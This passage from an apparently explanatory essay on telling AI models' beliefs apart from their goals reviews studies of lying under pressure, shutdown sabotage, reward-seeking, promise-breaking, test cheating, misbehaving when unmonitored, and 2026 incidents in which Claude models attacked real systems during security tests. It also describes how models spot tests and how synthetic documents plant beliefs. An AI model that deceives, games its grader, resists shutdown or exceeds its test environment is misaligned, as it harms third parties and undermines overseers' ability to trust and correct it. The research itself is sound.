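Of the 100 patients the model sends for tests, 36 are ill, compared with 24 of the 100 it doesn't send, so it fails the independence test. It may believe that the old patients are at greater risk and not report this, or it may sincerely believe that everyone's risk is 30% but treat a missed illness as worse in an old person. Yamin and colleagues concede that observations of this kind can't distinguish these explanations, and they choose to count anything in the model's choices that predicts the outcome as belief. Their test therefore needs an exclusion restriction, as Rambachan's test of judges did, and anyone investigating whether a model's goals are at fault can't assume that the restriction holds.

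### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

A single stated number is a noisy measurement, and a model may be consistent across many answers even if none of them is exactly right. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each of 500 cases. They did this in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

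Three of the questions asked the model to give the event's probability as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words. The other thirteen asked for decisions, and twelve of these came in matched sets of three. For instance, one question might set a rule to act if the probability was at least 20%, another might state that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and the third might offer a bet that would win 4 points or lose 1. An agent that maximises expected points or minimises expected loss would use the same 20% threshold in all three.

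Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision $j$, the log odds that the model acts are

$$\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on some cases. In new cases, they inferred $z$ from the answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, or did the reverse. Their main score is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order; chance would give 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the answer to the plain request for a numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

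Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case a second hidden number, but this did not improve the predictions. A special concern like the one in the example of the old and young patients, if it varied from case to case separately from the risk, should have affected several decisions at once and shown up as a second number. Such concerns seem to have played little part, at least in these three domains.

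The scale of $z$ is another matter. Smolin and Wilder fix it by assuming that the stated probability equals $z$ on average. Suppose instead that the odds behind a model's actions are always $k$ times the odds it states, and that it acts when those odds exceed $T$. In terms of the stated belief, it acts when

$$\frac{z}{1-z}>\frac{T}{k}.$$

The constant bias disappears into the threshold, which an observer will naturally take for a fact about the model's goals or its obedience. With $k=\tfrac12$, a model that follows every instruction perfectly would look like this:

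| Threshold in the instructions | 5% | 10% | 20% | 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold the observer would estimate | 9.5% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 50% |

A model would produce the same figures if it acted on exactly the probabilities it stated but gave false alarms twice the weight its instructions required.

Comparing the three framings helps because a constant bias in belief would shift the thresholds equally in all of them. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet, which a constant bias cannot explain. These models may have been averse to risk or may have misread the bet. The framing had little effect on the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the instructed ones. The simplest explanation for their behaviour is that they state roughly the belief they act on and follow the instructions.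 Otherwise, a bias in the stated belief would have to cancel out a departure from the instructions.

A developer could use the method by estimating $k$ from decisions where the instructions set the threshold and the model has no apparent reason to disobey, then applying that estimate to decisions where the model sets its own threshold. The calculation would be sound only if the bias stayed the same when the model had more at stake.

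A stated probability may also apply only to the conversation in which the model gave it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked them repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. A developer who questions a fresh copy of a coding agent may therefore learn a belief that the agent that deleted the directory did not have. Asking the agent before it acts, however, may change its decision. The developer can avoid both problems by restarting a saved conversation twice, once to ask for the probability and once to let the agent act.

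### Comparisons that show how things turned out

Besides asking for probabilities, economists ask people to choose between hypothetical options. Ameriks and colleagues, whose work Koşar and O'Dea discuss, offered older people hypothetical jobs with flexible hours to learn whether people stop work abruptly because they prefer to or because employers don't offer such jobs. They found that the lack of such jobs was a large part of the reason.

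Machine-learning researchers use choices of this kind to teach goals to AI systems. They show a person two short stretches of behaviour, called partial trajectories, and ask which is better. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, examine how a system should interpret the answer if the person may have false beliefs. A partial trajectory consists of states and actions $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ and ends in a state $s_T$. They compare three rules by which the person might score it:

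| Score | Formula | What the person is judging |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | Only the rewards shown |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t\big[Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)\big]$ | How far each move falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | The rewards shown, plus what the person expects to follow |

Their example is a robot looking for treasure, to which we add some numbers. Seven cells stand in a row, with the treasure in cell 7 and the robot in cell 2, and each step carries a penalty of 1. One trajectory goes one step left, to cell 1, and the other goes two steps right, to cell 4. Some people believe that the row ends at cell 1, and others believe that it wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 1 arrives at cell 7.

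| Score | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, row ends | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, row wraps around | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return, row ends | −7 | −5 |
| Bootstrapped return, row wraps around | −2 | −5 |

Partial return implausibly favours the step left whatever the person believes. The other two scores predict the same choices here, but a system that learns from those choices will draw different conclusions depending on which score it uses. Suppose the row really ends, but the person thinks it wraps around and prefers the step left. A system that knows the row ends, and interprets the choice as cumulative advantage, has to find a reward that makes stepping left the best move in the real row, so it will infer that the person wants the robot at the left-hand end. A system that uses bootstrapped return can attribute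 the preference to $V$, the person's mistaken expectations about what happens after cell 1.

The system can estimate $r$ and $V$ separately because $V$ depends only on the last state. If two trajectories end in the same cell, $V$ cancels and the choice depends only on rewards. Once the system has estimated the rewards, it can estimate $V$ from comparisons between trajectories that end in different cells.

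Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over whole infinite futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person imagines the future unfolding in some fixed way, and prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it to the one they imagine after the other. The imagined future may be quite wrong, as long as the starting point makes no difference to how often each state occurs in it in the long run.

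By their Alignment Theorem, some pair of functions $(r,V)$ then accounts for all the person's choices, and in any such pair $r$ correctly represents the person's preferences over whole futures. To prove the first part, they subtract the long-run average reward from every reward. The total for an imagined future is then the sum of the rewards shown plus a term that depends only on the last state, which is the form of the bootstrapped return. To prove the second part, they consider long trajectories with the same ending. If two reward functions disagreed about a state and action by more than a change of scale and a constant, some long mixture of the best and worst rewards would rank above a repetition of that state and action under one function and below it under the other. The person's choice between the mixture and the repetition would rule out one of the functions.

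In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. Their choices differed, yet the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state trajectories to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when the choices depended more on expectations about the future, and faster when both trajectories ended in the same place.

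This does not contradict the proof that actions cannot separate beliefs from rewards, because a trajectory includes the outcome as well as the agent's actions. Suppose an observer offers the eager and the optimistic agent a choice between two finished episodes, one in which the agent proceeded and succeeded and one in which it asked. The eager agent values the success at 3 + 10 = 13 and the optimistic agent values it at 10, while both value asking at 7. Their beliefs about the chance of success don't affect these values, because the outcome is already known. The difference of 3 is the eager agent's liking for proceeding.

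The result depends on how people choose. If they score trajectories by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three methods recovers their goals. This is plausible, since people often praise a sensible move that turned out badly. The proof also requires people to rank arbitrary sequences of states and actions, including some that could never occur.

Marklund and Van Roy built the method for human choosers who want a machine to understand them. To use it on an AI system, a developer would show the system pairs of logs and ask which it prefers. The developer would have to assume that the system judges logs by the same reward it acts on. A language model may judge logs by a careful reviewer's standards but act on different ones when it has a task to finish. The logs would also have to include everything the system's reward depends on, such as whether anyone noticed the deletion.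 Finally, the system would have to answer sincerely, but a reckless agent has an obvious reason to choose the log in which the agent asked first, even if it prefers the other.

### Lies that look like errors

Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests. A reckless coding agent needs only a simple strategy to do so. Suppose it knows the risk that each directory is an only copy, and deletes whenever that risk is below 50%:

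| True risk, known to the agent | Directories | What it does | Risk it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | deletes | 5% |
| 25% | 100 | deletes | 5% |
| 45% | 100 | deletes | 5% |
| 65% | 100 | leaves alone | 65% |

The agent deletes every directory it rates at 5% and none it rates at 65%. Once we know its stated probability, we learn nothing more from its action, and its choices shift with that probability in the right direction, so it passes both tests. A quarter of the directories it rated at 5% turn out to be the only copies. Because this reckless agent lies about its probabilities, we can't distinguish it by observation from a careful agent that badly underestimates risk.

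In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate lies from errors by asking a model the same thing in different circumstances. They define a lie as a statement that the model makes in order to be believed and that differs from what it believes, and an inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the truth. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or lie about facts it knows. They point out that many supposed tests of honesty measure only how much a model knows.

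Each of the roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a misleading press statement. Three neutral prompts ask for the fact directly. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions are added to check that the model is consistent. If the neutral answers agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the answer under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief about that fact.

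The comparison assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes (an exclusion restriction). Ren and colleagues therefore left out any prompt that claimed new evidence for the falsehood, because such a claim could reasonably change the model's belief. For some examples, they could do without the neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts while encouraging it to tell the user something else.

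Models from early 2025, since replaced by newer ones, lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Developers therefore cannot expect models to stop lying as their beliefs become more accurate.

The benchmark defines a model's belief as what it consistently answers when nobody is pressing it to lie. This is sensible for the poverty rate, which a model has no reason to hide in a neutral conversation, but it fails for an agent with a lasting reason to mislead. If the reckless coding agent calls the directory a backup whenever anyone asks, the benchmark would class it as honest but mistaken.

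Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee that such an agent will learn to be honest. The problem, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021, is to train a system to report what it believes even about things its trainers cannot observe. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. An honest agent, which gives the answer it thinks most likely to be true, does as well in training as an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer it thinks the engineer would mark as right.

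If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the same answers are best for both agents, so they receive the same rewards. A training method that may return any agent whose behaviour is optimal in training could therefore return either one. They differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to see. The engineer's mistakes in training can make the problem worse. If those mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, then under some technical conditions every agent that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.

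The theorem assumes that the agent and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers clearly to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The most important assumption is that training does not favour one agent over another if they behave equally well. The theorem would therefore not apply to a method that favoured honest agents for some other reason, perhaps because honesty was easier to learn, or to one that used evidence from inside the network. It also shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely that is.

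Scoring rules do not solve the problem either, because a deployed model usually gains nothing from an honest answer. Its honesty depends on what training has led it to pursue.

Questions about an agent's past beliefs are especially vulnerable to this problem. After the deletion, the company can establish that the directory was the only copy, but it has no record of what the agent took it to be. A mistaken agent would honestly answer "I thought it was a backup", but an evaluation simulator would give the same answer if reviewers tend to accept it. Anthropic has already had to retract a claim it had based on a model's stated beliefs.

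## Changing what the system believes and watching what it does

A developer who can't trust a model's account of its beliefs can still change those beliefs and record what the model does next. This is called a belief intervention. The experimenter takes two goals that lead to the same action under the model's current beliefs, looks for a belief that would make them lead to different actions, and gives the model that belief. For example, if a coding agent is told that a directory has no backup, the mistaken agent will ask before deleting it, while the reckless one will delete it anyway. Developers did much the same in 2026 when they edited transcripts of real incidents and let the model continue from there.

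Which belief the experimenter changes limits what the experiment can reveal. An agent that wants to protect the records and an agent that wants to look careful will both ask before acting once they know there is no backup. To tell them apart, the experimenter must change a different belief, for instance by convincing the agent that nobody will ever read the log. The method also depends on an exclusion restriction, which means the intervention must change the agent's beliefs without changing its goals.

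### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. This might suggest that the models wanted to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) examines another explanation, that the models did not know which of two instructions mattered more to the user.

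The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a command that fetched one problem at a time. The third problem came with a notice that using the command again would shut the machine down before the model could submit its answers. Only using the command immediately counted as compliance, so even looking at the shutdown script counted as resistance. The table compares the results, from 1,000 runs each, with what we would expect from a model with each of three simple goals.

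| Instructions and set-up | Wants what the user most wants | Wants above all to finish the problems | Wants above all to survive | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | unclear | resists | resists | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | unclear | resists | resists | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | complies | resists | resists | 100% |
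| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | complies | resists | resists | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | complies | complies | resists | 100% |

Only the first goal fits every row. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs under each of the last three conditions. When Gemini resisted despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned a need to complete its main task or save its progress. The clarified instruction seems to have corrected a belief about what the user wanted.

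A weaker wish to survive could still be present. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3%, which under the logit rule with $\sigma=1$ makes complying worth at least 5.8 more to it than resisting. That figure is the value to the model of following a clear instruction minus the value of everything that favours resisting, and the experiment does not measure the two separately. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival remains possible. Models still sometimes resisted under Palisade's own clarified prompts, which also worked less well in Google DeepMind's version of the test, so the result depends on the wording.

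In the discussion under the post, one reader argued that the model may well have recognised that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, but ranked explicit instructions higher. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful step that a model might find useful. The reply distinguished a model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its assigned task from one that learned in training to preserve itself whatever the task. The first kind of resistance is enough to explain these results. It is also less worrying if a line in the prompt can reliably override it, but the two sides disagreed on that point.

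The experiment has two weaknesses as an attempt to change only what the model believes. First, the instruction tells the model what the user wants, but a model that adopts whatever goal its prompt contains would also acquire a new goal from it. Second, the model may not have believed the threat, and a model that wants to survive has no reason to resist a shutdown it thinks is fake. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it resisted without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the runs where it resisted despite one.

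### Two copies with opposite beliefs

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that pursues what its developers intend and a model that pursues the grader's approval behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second disposition reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

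Stating those beliefs in the prompt is easy, but a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one transcript and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning. They wrote a description of a world in which some fact is true and had a language model expand it into about 4,600 articles, memos and transcripts set in that world. They then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents. The documents described what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, because the model might have copied any behaviour they described.

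Instilling a single belief is not enough to identify a model's goal. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them too, or reading about comprehensions in the documents may simply have made it more likely to use them. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read about a fictional European rule in favour of comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and so adopted them.

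The solution was to train two copies of the model on opposite facts. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse this. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

$$\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

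where each rate is how often that copy's output has the feature.

A simple model of our own shows what this achieves. Let the log odds of using the feature be $b+gx+dy$. Here $x$ is 1 if the model believes that the grader prefers the feature and −1 if it believes the opposite, $y$ is the same for the other party, and $b$ covers habit and whatever is on the model's mind. While the two parties agree, $x=y$, and behaviour depends only on the sum $g+d$. The two copies have log odds of $b+g-d$ and $b-g+d$, so the difference between them is

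$$2(g-d).$$

The habit $b$ cancels out. A positive gap means the model gives the grader more weight than the other party, but it does not determine $g$ itself. The gap would be zero whether the model gave both parties no weight or the same large weight. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

### Results from the o3 training run

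They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training. The parties were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control. Covering six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

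Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other parties grew between the first and last checkpoints, with a posterior probability that rounds to 100% in each case. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the one between users and European law probably grew too (98%). The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others, and all these results come from one training run.

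Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing a task. In their test, the model needs a restricted tool to complete some code, and the only way to get access is to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
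| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, so it was not mistaken about what its developers wanted. It still carried out a plan that it described as "explicit deception".

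When Højmark and colleagues stated the same conflicts in the prompt instead of in documents, both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did so no more than the early one, and often less. They think the late checkpoint was more inclined to reason about being tested, and its written reasoning supports this. But they reject the prompt method partly because it didn't show the rise they expected and had found with documents, so the prompt results can't count as independent support for that rise.

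### Models whose goals the researchers knew

To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party that the version had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

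On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users on all four sets. That is plausible, but before it saw any documents, the same version had sided with users in 72% of separate tests. A tester who did not know its history would have concluded from these results that it cared more about the grader.

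They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b took up cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the training had taught the models to seek the grader's approval more broadly, not just to edit tests.

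### Whether the documents change beliefs

All of these results assume that the documents give the model a belief and not just a new way of answering questions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this with 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One test was whether the model used a fact in loosely related tasks. For example, a model that had learned from documents that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes oven software. The other tests were whether the model kept to the fact when challenged and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for facts it had learned normally.

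Facts from documents usually passed all three tests. Facts stated in a prompt influenced related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Direct edits to the network worked badly throughout. Documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

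*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on such documents with the facts listed in its system prompt. The resulting beliefs were firmer than those from prompting alone, but they gave way more under repeated push-back than beliefs from ordinary document training.

Passing these tests may not be enough to show that a model has taken on a belief. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used about 56,000 documents to teach a model that cheating on training tasks is acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model endorsed this in conversation, under challenge and when judging its own outputs. The researchers then trained it on tasks where it could cheat. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave elsewhere. Describing the cheating as acceptable in a prompt during training prevents this, but the documents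 did not. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not.

Jose and Stastny tried to instil a belief that was partly a value judgement and had to displace an existing association between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to create a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, later training generalised as the documents implied. A belief about a grader's taste in quotation marks is closer to this second case because it contradicts little that a model has already learned, although it is less believable that a company's leadership would have firm views on quotation marks.

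Højmark and colleagues scanned the reasoning in about 80,000 outputs for signs of disbelief and found one in which a model suspected that its information about the grader might be false. The scan could not detect doubts that a model did not write down. Readers of the paper asked whether the method works only because no developer yet uses it in training, so models have never had a reason to distrust documents. Højmark and colleagues are unsure that it will work on more capable models, which might notice the change and hide their preferences. Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether a fine-tuned model holds a belief is no easier than checking whether any other model does.

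### Whether the two beliefs are equally strong

The gap also assumes that the model believes the documents about the grader as firmly as those about the other party, and has both equally in mind when it acts. If the strengths of the two beliefs are $s_G$ and $s_D$, the difference in log odds becomes

$$2(g\,s_G-d\,s_D).$$

A model that cares equally about both parties ($g=d=1$) but holds the second belief a fifth as strongly ($s_G=1$, $s_D=0.2$) has a gap of 1.6 in the grader's favour. This is the same problem as with agents A and B, because behaviour depends on the product of a belief and a goal.

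Højmark and colleagues matched the number and length of the documents for each party, and the o3 checkpoints could state both parties' preferences when asked. But while working on tasks, they wrote about the grader's preferences and almost never about anyone else's. After training on both sets of documents, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership correctly reported the European law's preference only 27% of the time, compared with 100% when it had read only the documents about the law. It could learn the fact, but the competing preference of the party it wanted to please interfered with its recall.

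The gap grew during o3's training, which a constant imbalance could not explain but a growing one could. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents more often, even in reasoning of the same length. Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gaps using only outputs in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The gap still rose against each of the other parties, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each case. This check helps, but an output counted if it correctly recalled just one party's preference, and at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs qualified on each of the ten tasks added to the original four.

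### Whether the documents leave goals alone

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may change more than the network's beliefs. Before training on the documents, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b acted for their intended party in 67% to 72% of separate tests. Afterwards the figure was 37% to 46%, still about three times as often as they acted for either of the other parties. Training on the documents had weakened the goals it was meant to reveal, so the method may understate a disposition that further training can weaken.

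The opposite error would be to create a bad disposition and mistake it for a hidden one. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) investigated this with models that misbehave only when they think nobody is watching. Such a model may distrust a notice that monitoring is off, so they trained the models on documents that made the notice credible. After this training, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to seek reward took the unwanted action in 33% of unmonitored runs, up from 9%, and in under 1% of monitored runs. The same procedure had no such effect on the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, and documents on an unrelated subject did not significantly increase the rate.

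These controls make it likely that most of the change came from beliefs. But in a separate coding experiment, where Kimi K2.6 was told to maximise its test score, cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%, so the documents evidently did more than make one notice believable. Training on the documents also often damaged the models' reasoning, though Haroen and colleagues reduced this damage with a further training step.

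They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a change in goals that takes effect only when the notice appears. A model that believes the notice would produce the same results as one that has come to like misbehaving whenever it sees the notice. An experimenter could try to tell them apart with a decision where the notice matters but misbehaviour is not an option, such as whether to save a separate copy of a log because the monitoring system is not keeping one. Only the model that believes the notice has a reason to save the copy.

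A small or absent effect is hard to interpret in either study. The model may lack the disposition, the documents may not have changed what it believes, or it may not have recalled them at the right moment. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a method that worked, and someone testing an unfamiliar model would not know when to stop trying.

### Approval as an end or as a means

Even if all three assumptions hold, a large grader gap does not show why a model wants the grader's approval. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may want something else and expect its developers to retrain it if it scores low. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, because both do whatever they believe the grader rewards.

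The two could behave very differently once approval stopped being useful, which suggests another belief intervention. Researchers could use documents to convince a model that the grader still scores every answer but nobody uses the scores. A model that values approval for its own sake would keep pleasing the grader, while one that did so only to avoid retraining would have no reason to continue, and its behaviour might begin to show what it wanted instead.

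## When the goal distorts the belief

An agent's goals may influence its beliefs, but every method described so far treats the two as separate inputs to its decisions. For example, a coding agent that wants to free up disk space may conclude that an ambiguous directory is a spare copy because that conclusion lets it finish the job. This is a motivated belief, meaning one that depends on what the agent wants as well as on its evidence. Motivated beliefs blur the distinction between a mistaken agent and a reckless one, because the agent's goal has helped to produce its mistake.

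### Motivated belief in economics

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave the idea its standard economic form. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), they model a person who tends to put off hard work. Confidence in their own ability gets this person to start, which gives them a reason to forget or play down signs of low ability. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), they describe people more generally as balancing the comfort or usefulness of a belief against the harm of being wrong. People may avoid unwelcome information or explain it away. The direction of the error depends on what the person wants, unlike that of a mechanical bias such as misjudging all small probabilities.

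A toy version shows how this affects agents like A and B, whose behaviour depended on $L$, how bad harm is for them, and $k$, the factor by which they misjudge the odds of harm. Let $G$ be what finishing the task is worth to an agent. Suppose that lowering its believed log odds of harm by $b$ is worth $\lambda Gb$ to it, because it can then carry on with a clear conscience, and costs it $b^2/2$ in bad decisions. The best choice is $b=\lambda G$, so

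$$k=e^{-\lambda G}.$$

If $\lambda G=1$, the agent's believed odds of harm are 37% of what the evidence supports. If the task becomes twice as valuable to the agent, that figure falls to 14%. A tendency to stop reasoning at a convenient answer is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't deliberately choose its beliefs.

### Why an exclusion restriction fails

Changing the stakes reveals an agent's belief only if the belief itself stays the same. For an agent with a liking $\ell$ for proceeding, the value of proceeding is $\ell+\hat pw$, which normally rises with the worth of success $w$ at the rate $\hat p$. If the agent's belief depends on the stakes, the rate is instead

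$$\hat p(w)+w\,\hat p'(w),$$

and the observer will attribute all of it to $\hat p$. Suppose the eager agent, which has a liking of 3 for proceeding, is also prone to wishful thinking, and its believed chance of success is $0.8-3/w$:

| Worth of success | Optimistic agent's belief | Value of proceeding | Eager agent's belief | Value of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 3 + 5.0 = 8.0 |
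| 11 | 0.80 | 8.8 | 0.53 | 3 + 5.8 = 8.8 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 0.65 | 3 + 13.0 = 16.0 |

The two agents behave identically at all these stakes. The same construction works for any liking $\ell$, with the belief $0.8-\ell/w$, as long as this is between 0 and 1. Varying the stakes therefore no longer identifies the belief or the liking, even if the observer knows exactly how much success is worth to the agent.

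Varying the evidence has the same problem, because an agent's goals may also affect how much new facts change its belief. This may have happened with the employers whose response to productivity figures depended on their implicit biases.

### Three explanations of the 2026 incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model was told to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real targets in the belief that they were part of the simulation. The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated.

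A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems in the incidents. In September, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness.

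There are at least three explanations to compare. The model may have made a sincere mistake. It may have known that the targets were probably real and cared little about the harm. Or its belief may have been bent by the task. The numbers below are invented, but they show how all three can lead an agent to stop only when the evidence makes it 99% likely that the target is real:

| | Sincere mistake | Little concern for harm | Belief bent by the task |
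|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of attacking a real target, relative to the gain from finishing ($L$) | 9 | 1/99 | 9 |
| Believed odds that the target is real, relative to the odds the evidence supports ($k$) | 1/891 | 1 | 1/891 |
| Evidence needed before it stops | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Its belief when the evidence supports 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Belief of a fresh copy with the same background facts but no task | 1% | 90% | 90% |
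| Its belief if finishing becomes more valuable | stays at 1% | stays at 90% | falls below 1% |

The product $kL$ is 1/99 in every column, so stopping at near-certainty doesn't show which explanation is correct. Strengthening the evidence from 50% to 90% changes none of the three agents' actions. Raising the harm doesn't distinguish them either, because if $L$ doubles while $k$ stays the same, each agent's cut-off falls from 99% to 98%. The explanations differ in what the agent believes, and in whether that belief changes when the agent has nothing to gain from it.

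An agent with no concern for harm could also stop attacking a system once it was certain that the system was real and unconnected with the exercise. It might conclude that the hidden data can't be there and that the attack is a waste of time.

### Mythos 5

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository and then got into a real company's database. Anthropic restarted the model from two points in the transcript, after adding technical signs that the systems around it were either real or simulated. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of reality raised from about 11% to 88% the share of runs in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. From the earlier point, it acted outside the test environment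 in 74% to 89% of runs, whichever signs Anthropic had added.

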